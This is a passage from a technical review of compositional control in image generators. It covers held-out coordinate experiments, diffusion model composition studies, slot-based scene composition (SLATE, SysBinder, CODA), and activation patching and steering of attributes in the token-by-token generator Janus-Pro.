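where $\kappa_x$ is 1 if the two positions share a column and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_y$ does the same for rows. $K$ is therefore 1 when the positions share a column or a row. The measured similarities showed much the same pattern. The formula is an idealisation, though, because it gives equal weight to every picture in the column or row, while the actual drawings seem to rely most on those nearest to the requested position.

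Training does not rule this strategy out. A decoder that multiplies stripes can have the same error on the training positions as one that looks up stored pictures. Their outputs differ only in the region with no training pictures, where training cannot correct them.

Superposition can occur with just one factor. The researchers also trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For angles in that gap, it drew something close to a pixel-by-pixel blend of the 4s at 160 and 200 degrees.

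### How the layers mix the coordinates again

The input keeps $x$ and $y$ apart, so the researchers looked for the layer at which the separation breaks down. For each layer they measured how the activations change when $x$ increases slightly and how they change when $y$ does. These changes are two vectors. If $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ are their squared lengths and $g_{xy}$ is their inner product, the factorisation score is

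$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}.$$

The score is 1 when the two changes are at right angles. When they are identical, all three quantities are equal and the score is 0.5, its lowest possible value.

The score and a linear probe's accuracy in reading the coordinates both fell gradually from layer to layer, with local-bump codes and with ramp codes. The drop was sharper in shallow networks with a ramp code, probably because they had to expand two numbers into a whole picture in very few steps. The decline was smoother but larger in fully connected networks.

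A network could draw the dot correctly without this decline. Moving a round dot sideways and moving it upwards produce pixel changes at right angles to each other, so a perfect output would score 1. But a layer in which each unit responds to one small patch of positions would also score close to 1, and such a layer could store a picture for every patch. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a network handles the coordinates separately.

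The researchers suggest that the hole in the data causes the mixing. The coordinates fill a complete square but the training pictures do not, so the layers stretch and squeeze the square to fit. They found strong distortion in the held-out region, but it is less certain that this distortion produces the extra dots. Convolutional and fully connected networks distorted the region in opposite ways but failed similarly. In the experiment with the rotated 4, the network still blended stored pictures even though the layers showed no significant distortion.

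### Drawing each coordinate as a picture

The first remedy changes the architecture. Each column number and each row number gets its own learned $N \times N$ map, where $N$ is the side of the picture, so there are $2N$ maps in total. The rest of the network combines the map for the requested column with the map for the requested row. Each map is a sum of simple patterns,

$$W_{ij} = \sum_{n=1}^{r} \lambda^{(n)}\, v^{(n)}_i\, u^{(n)}_j,$$

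and training adds two penalties to the drawing error. One is the entropy of the squared weights $\lambda^{(n)}$ after scaling them to sum to 1. It is zero when a single pattern carries all the weight, so it favours maps of low rank. The other is the variance of the entries within each $v^{(n)}$ and $u^{(n)}$, which discourages maps that single out individual pixels. If $v$ is constant and only $u$ varies, every row of the map is the same and the map is a set of vertical stripes.

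With both penalties, the learned maps did show stripes along the right axis, and the network drew dots in the held-out region, even when that region was a corner. The researchers then removed the penalties separately:

- With neither penalty, the error was lowest on training positions and highest on held-out ones.
- The entropy penalty alone helped slightly on held-out positions.
- The variance penalty alone helped much more there, but raised the error on training positions.
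- Both together gave the lowest held-out error while keeping the training error low.

The version without penalties had the same $2N$ maps, so giving each coordinate its own picture isn't enough. The penalties were needed to push those pictures towards stripes.

### Training on stripes

The other remedy leaves the decoder unchanged and adds $N$ vertical and $N$ horizontal stripe images to the training set, each representing a single coordinate. For a vertical stripe, the input gives the column and sets the row to −1 to mark it as absent.

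A network trained only on stripes has never been given two coordinates together. When given both, it draws a plus sign, with the stripes crossing at the right place. It has learned to add the stripes but not to keep only their intersection. If the training data also includes some dots from outside the held-out region, the network learns that step and draws proper dots inside the region too.

A network could do this with simple arithmetic. If each stripe has darkness 1, their sum is 2 where they cross and 1 along the arms. Subtracting 1 and setting negative values to zero leaves only the crossing. The activations fit this account, since units in the first layer responded in stripes and some units in later layers responded to a single spot.

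With dots alone, the number of training pictures a network needed to place the dot correctly 90% of the time grew roughly as $N^3$, where $N$ is the side of the picture in pixels. Doubling the side therefore multiplies the number of training pictures by eight, although it only quadruples the number of pixels. With stripes alone, the number grew in proportion to $N$. The mixed training set had $2N$ stripes and about $7N$ dots, or roughly 250 pictures for a side of 28. The test takes the darkest pixel as the position, so a network trained on stripes alone is counted as correct if it draws a plus sign in the right place. The figures for stripes alone therefore measure control over position, not the ability to draw a dot.

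Both remedies require knowing what a picture of one factor looks like. A column is easy to picture on its own, but it's unclear what picture would show "square" without a size or a position. The researchers present the task as a toy and do not claim that their methods work everywhere. They had not tried them on standard disentanglement datasets, natural images or large generators. The experiment is strongest as a counterexample, because perfect coordinates did not let the user place even a dot, which is about as simple a combination of two factors as a picture can contain.

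### The same problem in diffusion models

Diffusion models build a picture in many steps, which might have allowed them to remove surplus dots. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained a diffusion transformer with 22 million parameters to draw one circle, with $x$ and $y$ as separate input tokens. The model drew the circle within two pixels of the requested position 100% of the time at trained positions and 97.4% of the time at positions between them. The second result is weak evidence that the model can generalize to new positions, because the training positions were so close together that a model could meet the two-pixel limit by drawing the circle at the nearest one.

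For positions at least four pixels outside the trained square, accuracy fell to 29.7%, and the model sometimes drew several circles. A version with about 306 million parameters reached 42.5%, but results varied so much between training runs that the gain may be due to chance. A version that worked on the codes of a pretrained VAE scored 0%. The dot experiment left a gap within the range of the training data, but these positions lie outside that range. This test is harder in one respect, because the coordinate values themselves never appeared in training.

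Sethi and colleagues also withheld some pairings of values that each appeared in training. When training included a quarter of the position-shape pairings, the model drew the right shape in 12.9% of the missing ones, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four shapes (circle, square, triangle and diamond). The figure rose to 54.6% with half the pairings and 100% with three quarters. The shapes nearly always appeared in the right place. Colour was much easier to combine with position, and the model scored 97.4% with a quarter of those pairings. Colour and position affect the same pixels, so shared pixels alone cannot explain why some pairs of factors are hard to recombine.

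An out-of-range position also made other properties less accurate. In a model that took size, position, shape and colour as inputs, moving only the position out of range reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32% and size accuracy to 79.5%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Moving only the size out of range did not affect the other three. Poor coverage in one property can therefore reduce selectivity in others.

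Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, used scenes of spheres and cubes and gave each property its own one-hot code. They arranged ten values of one property against ten of another in a table and withheld up to eight of its ten diagonals from training. Here too, clean inputs did not guarantee that the model could recombine properties. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as more diagonals were withheld, though larger training sets helped. Accuracy held up best when a sphere's colour was paired with a cube's colour, and suffered most when a colour was paired with the direction from one sphere to another.

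*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports a more favourable result. A diffusion transformer learned to draw every unseen combination in a simple dataset of shapes when it received the exact continuous value of each property. When the researchers rounded these values to categories or sometimes left them out during training, it failed to draw some combinations. Exact inputs can therefore matter a good deal, even if they are not always sufficient.

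The closest parallel to drawing coordinates in image space is an experiment in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025). Bradley trained diffusion models on scenes with one to three objects, then requested more. A model given the positions as a list managed no more than three objects, while one given the same positions marked on a grid over the image managed up to seven. In the grid model, the denoising of each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby requested positions, whereas in the list model distant ones also influenced it. When Bradley built this local dependence into the list model's architecture, it managed up to nine objects. This is stronger evidence than the layer measurements in the dot experiment because Bradley changed the suspected cause and the result changed.

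It is less clear whether this carries over to large generators. Bradley prompted SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, for a dog, a horse and a cat side by side, in that order. Each word influenced different parts of the picture almost equally, and the model rarely put all three animals in the requested positions. SDXL's internal features separated concepts such as animals and art styles somewhat better than its pixels did, but Bradley calls these experiments only suggestive.

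*How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to try the stripe remedy, and it used diffusion models. Models trained on dots and stripes reached up to 70% accuracy in the held-out regions, and results were similar with only a fifth of the dots. The number of pictures needed for 60% accuracy grew with the square of the image's side length for dots alone, but linearly when stripes were added. The later study found cubic growth for dots alone, and the difference may be due to the lower accuracy threshold used here or the different kind of model. Training on stripes alone worked less well than it did for the later decoder, because the diffusion model usually drew only one of the two stripes.

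The two studies explain the benefit of the stripes differently. The 2024 study concluded that diffusion models learn separate representations of $x$ and $y$ and combine them well, but perform poorly on coordinate values missing from training. In the 2025 study, the decoder failed even when it was given separate coordinates, so the study attributes the benefit to the stripes teaching the network to draw each coordinate in the picture.

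Surplus dots can also appear when the training data isn't missing any combinations. Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, saw them early in the training of a diffusion model whose data covered the whole picture, but the dots disappeared as training went on.

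## A transformer that composes scenes from learned object codes

The decoders that drew surplus dots had to combine a column and a row that never occurred together in training. A generator can avoid this step by reusing codes that each describe a complete object, including its position. Singh, Deng and Ahn (2021) built such a generator, SLATE, in *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose*. OpenAI's DALL-E is a transformer that composes pictures from the words of a prompt. SLATE learns from pictures alone and uses object codes in place of words.

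### From a picture to object codes

SLATE first turns the picture into image tokens with a discrete VAE. For each patch of 4 × 4 pixels, an encoder assigns a probability to each of 1,024 or 4,096 possible tokens, depending on the dataset. A picture of 128 × 128 pixels therefore becomes 1,024 tokens. A decoder turns each token back into a patch, and training minimises the squared error between the original and reconstructed pictures. SLATE omits the usual divergence penalty because it made training less stable without any apparent benefit.

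Next, slot attention gathers the tokens into a few vectors called slots, which serve as the object codes. Locatello and colleagues had introduced this method in 2020. Each slot starts as a random vector. The network compares every slot $s_n$ with the vector $u_i$ that represents the token and position of patch $i$, and computes the weight

$$A_{n,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q(s_n)\cdot k(u_i)/\sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big(q(s_m)\cdot k(u_i)/\sqrt{d}\big)},$$

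where $q$ and $k$ are learned linear maps and $d$ is the length of the vectors they produce. The weights for a patch sum to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a patch only if the others lose it. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88% of the patch. Each slot then receives a weighted average of information from its patches, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot. After three or seven rounds, each slot is a list of 192 numbers that usually describes one object or one part of the background.

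Finally, a transformer generates the tokens one at a time, as a prompt-driven generator does, but with the slots in place of the prompt. It is trained to predict the tokens of the picture that the slots came from. The whole system is therefore an autoencoder, and it never combines slots from different pictures during training.

### Ordering a scene from a library

To make the slots reusable, Singh and colleagues collect them from all the training pictures and group similar ones with K-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $K$ centres. On Bitmoji, a dataset of cartoon faces, some clusters contain hair and others contain faces. A user chooses the clusters, the program picks one slot at random from each, and the transformer generates a picture from those slots. A user who wants a particular hairstyle can choose that slot directly.

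When a scene needs objects in suitable places, the researchers group slots by the part of the picture they cover rather than by their content. They can then choose positions that form a tower, or that are far enough apart to keep the objects from colliding, and sample a slot for each position.

This provides control over which known objects appear together, but not over the properties of an object, because a slot contains colour, shape and position in one vector. With 8 colours, 3 shapes and 10 positions, the library needs 240 slots to offer every possible object, while a library that stored the properties separately would need only 21 entries. If no training picture showed a red cube on the left, SLATE's library has no slot for one, even if it has red cubes on the right and blue cubes on the left.

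### Why separate drawings don't fit together

Earlier slot models used a pixel-mixture decoder. It draws a separate picture $\mu_n$ for each slot, along with a mask $\pi_n$ that says how strongly that picture counts at each pixel, and blends them:

$$\hat x_i = \sum_{n} \pi_{n,i}\, \mu_{n,i}, \qquad \sum_n \pi_{n,i} = 1.$$

A decoder that draws each slot separately has no access to the other slots while drawing one. In 3D Shapes, the slot for the floor also contains the object's shadow. The shadow fits during reconstruction because the floor and object come from the same picture. When a user combines the floor with a larger object from another picture, the decoder still draws the original object's smaller shadow. SLATE's transformer has access to all the slots and to the tokens it has already generated, so it can draw a shadow that fits the new object.

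The older decoder also has to be weak. In a picture of a white ball and a grey ball, a slot that represents only the white ball needs a network that outputs the same value everywhere, while a slot that represents both needs a network whose output changes with the balls' positions. A weak network learns the constant output much more easily, which pushes the slots towards single objects, but it also blurs fine detail. When Singh and colleagues replaced the weak decoder with a stronger convolutional network, single slots began to capture several objects or the whole scene. With the transformer, which is also a strong decoder, the slots mostly captured separate objects.

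An experiment on 3D Shapes supports the view that the transformer accounts for the better pictures. The FID of composed pictures worsened from 36.8 to 174.8 when a pixel-mixture decoder replaced SLATE's transformer. Giving slot attention ordinary convolutional features instead of tokens improved SLATE's FID to 32.1, so the tokens did not make the composed pictures more realistic on this dataset. Singh and colleagues suggest, based on the attention maps, that the tokens may still help the slots find separate objects when the decoder is a transformer.

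### Composed pictures and reconstructions

The researchers used seven datasets to compare SLATE with a baseline that also uses slot attention but has a pixel-mixture decoder. CLEVR-Mirror shows simple solids in front of a mirror, CLEVRTex shows similar solids with realistic textures, and Shapestacks shows towers of blocks. Textured MNIST places handwritten digits on textured backgrounds. The others are 3D Shapes, Bitmoji and CelebA.

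For each dataset, the researchers composed 40,000 pictures from random library slots and computed the FID against real pictures. They also asked people which model's pictures they preferred. Each pair of figures in the table lists the baseline first and SLATE second, and lower is better except for the votes.

| Dataset | Squared error of reconstructions | FID of reconstructions | FID of composed pictures | Votes for SLATE |
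|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 47.9 / 71.8 | 58.8 / 58.6 | 44.1 / 36.8 | 50.4% |
| CLEVR-Mirror | 29.6 / 50.0 | 56.0 / 37.4 | 63.8 / 41.6 | 84.7% |
| Shapestacks | 233.7 / 111.9 | 139.7 / 30.2 | 155.7 / 51.3 | 78.0% |
| Bitmoji | 388.7 / 261.1 | 67.7 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 15.8 | 95.1% |
| Textured MNIST | 295.2 / 149.0 | 180.0 / 55.0 | 245.1 / 64.2 | 84.3% |
| CelebA | 722.6 / 1,047.7 | 161.3 / 34.2 | 179.1 / 62.7 | 97.3% |
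| CLEVRTex | 526.2 / 498.4 | 193.0 / 58.9 | 195.8 / 93.8 | 99.0% |

SLATE's composed images have better FID than the baseline's on all seven datasets, even though the baseline has lower squared reconstruction error on 3D Shapes, CLEVR-Mirror and CelebA. The contrast is sharpest on CelebA, where SLATE's reconstruction error is 45% higher but people preferred its composed images 97% of the time.

Blur explains much of this. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), predicting grey (0.5) gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting black or white gives 0.5 on average. A model trained on squared error, like the baseline, can therefore reduce its error by blurring uncertain details. SLATE's transformer instead learns to predict tokens and must choose one for each patch.

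Reconstruction FID and composed FID rank the models the same way on every dataset, although the reconstructions are nearly tied on 3D Shapes. This makes it unclear how much of SLATE's advantage comes from composing. On Bitmoji, SLATE leads by about 56 points on both measures. On CLEVRTex, its lead shrinks from 134 points to 102 when the slots come from different pictures. The lead grows on only three datasets, 3D Shapes, CLEVR-Mirror and Textured MNIST. SLATE draws more realistic pictures in general, so only part of the improvement can come from making the slots fit together.

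Neither FID nor the votes measure whether the image contains what was requested. A decoder that ignored the slots and drew a random realistic scene would score well on both. The published examples show the chosen objects, and in edited Bitmoji faces the new hair replaces the old, but Singh and colleagues didn't count how often the image matched the request.

The researchers also requested kinds of scenes that never occurred in training. After training on CLEVR-Mirror scenes with three to six objects, SLATE drew scenes with zero, one, two, seven and eight. After training on single towers, it drew two side by side. On Bitmoji, the researchers combined hair from one gender with a face from the other. The FID was 43.8 on CLEVR-Mirror (62.4 for the baseline), 82.4 on Shapestacks (172.8) and 22.8 on Bitmoji (81.7). The Shapestacks figure is hard to interpret because even perfect pictures of two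 towers would differ from a collection of single towers. These tests cover new collections of objects, but each object still comes whole from the library.

### New combinations of properties within one object

Montero and colleagues (2024) tested whether models with slots can also draw an object whose properties never occurred together during training, using the same reconstruction test as in their work on VAEs. The Slot Attention model that drew the missing blue and purple oblongs had a squared error of 9.8 on them, up from 1.6 in training. For a Wasserstein autoencoder, the error rose from 18.7 to 180.3. On this dataset, reconstructions with an error below 20 usually look the same as the original.

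Such a threshold can be misleading. With half of the heart's rotations missing from dSprites, Slot Attention drew visibly wrong hearts, yet its error rose only from 1.5 to 3.1, far below the level of about 10 at which differences usually become visible. The heart's notch covers few pixels, so an error in its shape adds little to the total.

The researchers built the pentomino dataset to avoid such unfamiliar details. It has 960,000 pictures of 12 shapes at 40 angles, with varying size and position. They removed all rotations above 180 degrees for four of the shapes. Two of these, T and W, resemble other pentominoes at some angles, so a model could confuse them, while F and P are more distinctive. The simplified model, which has a single slot for the shape and ignores the background, drew the missing rotations well.

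It could even draw shapes that were missing from its training data at every angle. With one shape removed, the error on that shape was 2.5, close to the 2.2 for missing rotations, and with three removed it was 2.6. The error rose to 6.4 when half the shapes were missing, and some drawings came out deformed. The model apparently learned to combine the edges and corners that pentominoes share into new shapes.

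Montero and colleagues ran their experiments with Slot Attention and the simplified model. They also tried SLATE on dSprites and 3D Shapes and report that it performed much the same, but they give no figures. The transformer decoder is therefore not the deciding factor here.

These results show which combinations the decoder can draw when it is given the right slot. In each test, the encoder computed that slot from a picture that already showed the missing combination. A user who wants a T at 200 degrees and has no picture of one needs another way to find its slot. Attempts to read properties from the slots suggest that this could be difficult. The classifier that recognised only half of the missing combinations was fairly powerful, since a linear classifier couldn't identify the shape even for familiar combinations. The error in predicting rotation rose from 0.02 to 0.42. The experiment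 found no simple feature that someone could set to request the missing combinations.

Object codes may still make unfamiliar combinations easier to recognise. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about rendered scenes of three to six objects, some with combinations of properties absent from training. On the medium-difficulty version of CLEVRTex, a small question-answering network answered 58.8% of questions correctly with features from DINOv2, a widely used vision model, and 71.1% with slots computed from those features. With a larger network, the slots' advantage shrank to three percentage points, and on the easy version the original features did better. The study tested reading properties from images and did not generate any, so it provides no evidence about setting properties.

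### Changing one property of one object

The direct successor to SLATE divides each slot into parts. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, call these parts blocks and describe a model, SysBinder, in which each block should hold one property. A separate small network updates each block, and the block must then pass through a memory of learned prototype vectors. If $C_m$ is the list of prototypes for block $m$, the model replaces the block $s_{n,m}$ of slot $n$ with

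$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s_{n,m}\, C_m^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) C_m,$$

which is a weighted average of the prototypes. This limits what a block can store. When the researchers removed the memory, the slots still separated objects and carried as much information, but the blocks no longer specialised as well.

A user can give a red cube the colour of a blue sphere by finding the block that holds colour and swapping it between the two objects' slots. The transformer then draws a blue cube and a red sphere. SysBinder did this for colour, shape and position in simple scenes, for size and material in a harder dataset, and for material in textured scenes. The evidence is example pictures and disentanglement scores, which were nearly double those of earlier models on the two untextured datasets. The swaps are weak evidence of control over held-out combinations, because the simplest dataset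 has 8 colours and 3 shapes, and a model trained on ordinary scenes would normally see all 24 pairings.

*Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) takes a similar approach. Its model replaces one property of a target object with the value from a donor object, converts the result back into a slot and redraws the scene. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) does not use slot attention. Its training method mixes codes from different pictures, and the mixing rule determines whether the codes separate objects or properties.

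It may not be necessary to divide the slot at all. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, subtract the slot of an object from the slot of an otherwise identical object with one property changed. If $s_{red}$ and $s_{blue}$ are slots for a red cube and a blue cube, then

$$\delta = s_{blue} - s_{red}, \qquad s' = s + \delta,$$

where $s$ is the slot of another red object and $s'$ should make it blue. This works only if the change from red to blue has much the same direction for every object. The researchers tested this by computing each direction twice, from different objects, and measuring the cosine similarity of the two results. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

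For a modified version of SLATE on simple scenes, directions that represented the same property had a similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.16 for directions that represented different properties. The directions for a property are therefore similar but not identical, since two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.75 still differ by about 70% of that length. Some of the difference may not affect the picture, and averaging over many objects could reduce the rest. The published examples show the intended changes, including with diffusion decoders, but Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how often the edits succeed.

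When only an object's colour or size changes, its slot changes mainly along a few axes. In a dataset with 137 colours, colour changes were spread over roughly seven dimensions out of 192, and size changes over about three. Moving along the first colour axis mainly made objects lighter or darker. The picture changed smoothly along such axes, which is promising for calibration, but choosing an exact hue would require setting several numbers together. Finding the axes also requires pairs of pictures that differ in a single property, which are easy to render but hard to photograph.

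This evidence of shared directions seems to conflict with the pentomino study, where a linear classifier could not identify shape, but the tasks were very different. Gandhi and colleagues used scenes with three or four kinds of solid, while the pentomino model had to recognise twelve shapes at any angle. A direction may be enough to turn a cube into a cylinder but not to tell all rotated pentominoes apart.

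### Photographs

Most work on photographs still concerns whole objects. SlotAdapt, which Akan and Yemez (2025) introduced in *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, connects slots to a pretrained diffusion model. It can swap objects between pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, or add an object to another scene. *When Slots Compete* (2026) treats such edits as operations on sets, removing an object by leaving out its slots and inserting one by adding its slots to those of the target scene. In its examples, some small slots also affected the background, so the program has to keep them with the main background slot.

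A model can reconstruct a scene well even if its slots don't work separately. Nguyen, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*, show that an earlier model, Stable-LSD, redraws a scene well from all its slots but produces distorted pictures from single slots. Each slot evidently depends on information in the others. Their system, CODA, adds 77 fixed vectors that carry no information about the picture. Attention weights must sum to 1, and these vectors take up the weight that would otherwise spread over unrelated slots. During training, CODA also replaces half of a picture's slots with slots from another picture and penalises the encoder if the diffusion model can still denoise the original well.

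The researchers compared the FID of reconstructed COCO pictures with that of pictures made from randomly mixed slots.

| Model | FID of reconstructions | FID of mixed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 35.5 | 167.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| SlotAdapt | 10.9 | 40.6 |
| CODA | 10.7 | 31.0 |

Here the two measures rank the models in the same order, but SlotAdapt and CODA reconstruct almost equally well, while CODA's mixed scenes are clearly more realistic. All four models do much worse on mixed scenes, though the requests may cause some of the drop, because random mixing can leave out the background or combine objects that don't fit together. As with SLATE, the scores measure realism, not whether the requested objects appear.

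Control over single properties is less advanced. Gandhi and colleagues tested a basic version of CODA on MOVi-C, which places rendered objects on photographed backgrounds. The similarity between two estimates of the same change was only 0.22, compared with 0.10 for different changes. They attribute the low similarity to slots that split one object or merge several. Unreliable slots affect both kinds of edit, but replacing a whole object requires only a slot that contains it, while recolouring it also requires a direction that works for other objects.

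## Changing one attribute inside a token-by-token transformer

Recolouring an object through its slot requires a colour direction that also works for other objects. Janus-Pro, DeepSeek's token-by-token generator, has no slots, but Huang found a colour direction in its internal states that overrides the prompt in nearly every trial. The direction has this effect only when it is added along the whole sequence of image tokens. When it is added only to the earliest tokens, where several existing methods intervene, it does no better than a random direction.

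### A colour that a probe can read

Huang used the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, which draws an image as 24 rows of 24 tokens, from top to bottom. A linear probe on the states at the image positions predicted the finished object's colour correctly in 67.1% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten colours. Huang also trained an unusually small sparse autoencoder, with 256 features. It left only 3.7% of the variation in the states unexplained, and 148 of its features each responded to one colour.

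To test steering, Huang gave the model a prompt that asked for one colour, such as a blue car, and pushed its states towards another, such as red. When the push was applied only at the earliest tokens, the object took the new colour in 26.7% of trials. A random direction did about as well, so these changes probably came from disrupting the image generation rather than from colour information in the direction. When the prompt already asked for red, the same push strengthened the red. When the push was applied at all 576 tokens, the object took the new colour in nearly all trials.

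Huang calls the failure at the early tokens the readability–steerability gap. The arithmetic of a linear probe shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose the probe computes $\varphi(h) = w \cdot h + b$ from a state $h$, and someone wants it to return the value $v$. The edit

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{v - \varphi(h)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

always achieves this, because $\varphi(\tilde h) = v$. But it guarantees only the probe's output. The picture changes only if the rest of the computation depends on the state in the direction $w$. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, therefore calls a property steerable only if an edit of this kind changes the model's behaviour as a real change in the input would. Researchers have found the same gap in language models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on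 medical triage in which a readout of the internal states distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly, yet four kinds of intervention failed to make use of that information.

Adding the colour direction to all 576 tokens is the most useful method for someone who wants to set a colour, since it needs neither a second picture nor a search, but it is also reported in the least detail. Huang doesn't report how often a random direction succeeds when added to every token. Huang also states that the push recolours an object without disturbing its geometry, but gives no measurements of what else changes.

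### Copying states from a red car to a blue one

To find out which tokens matter, Huang used activation patching, copying states from the run for "a red car" (the donor) into the run for "a blue car" at a chosen layer and a chosen window of positions $W$. If the car comes out red, the pair has flipped. The causal support profile of an attribute $a$ is the share of pairs that flip for each window,

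$$C_a(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[a(x_i^{W}) = v_i\big],$$

where $x_i^{W}$ is the picture drawn after the overwriting and $v_i$ is the donor's value. This is the override test, repeated for different parts of the sequence.

Huang used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to check colour, size and material, and an object detector to check count and position. A plain red picture would pass a check for red, so a colour flip counted only if the picture also stayed similar to the unpatched one. Huang hasn't tested how much the results depend on the similarity threshold.

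The program overwrites only the run that includes the prompt. Huang used a guidance scale of 5, so the combined score for the next token is $\ell_u + 5(\ell_c - \ell_u) = 5\ell_c - 4\ell_u$, where $\ell_c$ is the score with the prompt and $\ell_u$ is the score without it. Guidance therefore multiplies any change the patch makes to $\ell_c$ by five.

At all six layers Huang tried, copying the states at the first 11 or 64 positions almost never changed the colour, while copying them at all 576 positions did. Huang concludes that an edit's effect depends on which part of the sequence it covers, not on the layer.

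At layer 0, the state at each position still consists largely of the token drawn just before it. Copying these states therefore gives the later layers a partly drawn red car, while the prompt still specifies a blue one. On this reading, the profile measures how much of a red car must already be drawn before the model continues in red despite the prompt.

Huang also checked that the copied attribute caused the flips. The table shows the number of flips at layer 0 when the donor differs in the tested attribute and when it differs in another one.

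| Attribute | Pairs | Matching donor, whole sequence | Non-matching donor, whole sequence | Matching donor, earliest tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 24 | 23 | 5 | 2 |
| Size | 22 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Material | 23 | 21 | 4 | 0 |

The controls are convincing for colour and material. For size, a donor that differed in an attribute other than size still changed CLIP's size classification in almost half the pairs. Huang attributes this to CLIP, which classifies "small" and "large" unreliably.

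### Where each attribute can still be changed

Huang summarises each profile by the number of leading tokens the program must copy before half the pairs flip. A small number means the top of the picture largely determines the attribute.

| Attribute | Tokens copied | 95% interval | Row reached | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 48 | 24–352 | 2 | 8 |
| Position | 84 | 72–168 | 4 | 3 |
| Size | 163 | 128–327 | 7 | 12 |
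| Colour | 186 | 156–220 | 8 | 11 |
| Presence of an object | 216 | 130–456 | 9 | 11 |
| Material | 232 | 184–402 | 10 | 9 |
| Action | 384 | 312–439 | 16 | 10 |

Huang's finer measurement for colour is 186 tokens. The main text contains two other figures that a reader could mistake for it. One is 144 tokens, which comes from six pairs and from windows that grew by 144 tokens at a time, so it locates the change only to the nearest quarter of the picture. The other is a range from 163 tokens for size to 232 for material, with colour in between.

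Even the finer figures are rough. In a check that added a vision-language model as a second evaluator, colour came out at 202 tokens under the original evaluator and 216 under the new one. Count came out at 120 under both, more than twice the figure in the table, but from only four pairs. The figure for position rests on three pairs. The table supports a broad order, with count and position before colour and material, but not a ranking of size, colour and material.

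Huang groups the attributes into structure (how objects are laid out) and appearance (how a single object looks). Object presence counts as structure, but it falls between colour and material, which are both appearance attributes. The grouping therefore describes count and position better than it describes structure in general.

In the samples, an early colour patch that copies the top of a red car's picture tints the background, but the car still comes out blue. Among blocks of 144 tokens, the one from 144 to 288 changes appearance most often, and it usually covers the body of the object.

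### Does the location of the window matter?

Huang planned a comparison in advance to test whether any sufficiently large window would work, wherever it lies. It used blocks of equal size at the top of the picture and over the object's body. Moving from the top block to the body block raised the flip rate for colour and size from 29% to 58% and lowered it for count and position from 62% to 52%. The two shifts differ by $29 - (-10) = 39$ percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 78.

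The interval barely excludes zero, and each attribute had only 10 to 12 usable pairs. Most of the effect comes from appearance. The middle block still changed count or position in about half the pairs, so the top of the picture does not permanently set the layout.

Another possibility is that the profiles only reflect when the object's pixels appear. Huang placed eight objects at the top, centre or bottom of the picture and copied four rows at a time. Copying rows 5 to 8 changed the colour in 37% of pairs, and copying rows 9 to 12 changed it in 32%. Copying any of the last eight rows never changed the colour. When Huang copied everything except one band, the most important band moved down as the object moved from the top to the centre.

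Huang concludes that the window moves with the object. The evidence is mixed, because about a third of the test conditions placed the object at the bottom, but the bottom rows never changed its colour. The rows above may already have determined the colour by then, in which case the order of drawing would matter as well as the object's position.

Huang then tested the colour window on 38 objects not used to choose it, copying 96 tokens each time. The chosen window changed the colour of 13 objects, compared with 10 for a window at the start, 8 for a random window and none for a late window. The difference from the late window is far too large to be chance, but the differences from the other two are not statistically significant. The 10 changes from the window at the start also weaken the claim that early edits cannot change colour, although a 96-token window covers four rows and an 11-token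 window covers less than half of one.

### Two other generators

Huang repeated the prefix measurements on LlamaGen-XL, which generates 256 tokens per image. Copying the first 16 tokens changed position in 50% of pairs but colour in only 7%. Size changed in half the pairs after 48 tokens were copied, colour after 64 and material after 128. In this experiment the program copied the state from which the model computes its next-token scores, so copying the whole sequence reproduced the donor's picture exactly.

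The order is less clear in the full results. Count needed 80 tokens, more than colour, but their intervals overlap. When Huang counted only flips that left the object recognisable, position needed 32 tokens and colour 80, and these intervals overlap too. LlamaGen-XL often failed to draw the arrangement in the prompt, so only 34 of 450 position pairs and 20 of 450 count pairs were usable.

On Lumina-mGPT 2.0, which generates 9,216 tokens, position needed a third of the sequence and colour needed half, with 18 pairs for each. The best-supported finding across the three models is that position settles before colour. Windows in the middle of the sequence have been tested only on Janus-Pro, and all the measurements come from a single researcher, so an outside replication would be valuable.

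### Four levels of control

Huang arranges the results in four levels, each harder to reach than the one before:

- A probe can read the attribute.
- Copying states from a donor picture can change it.
- A single direction added along the whole sequence can change it.
- A single direction added to the earliest tokens can change it.

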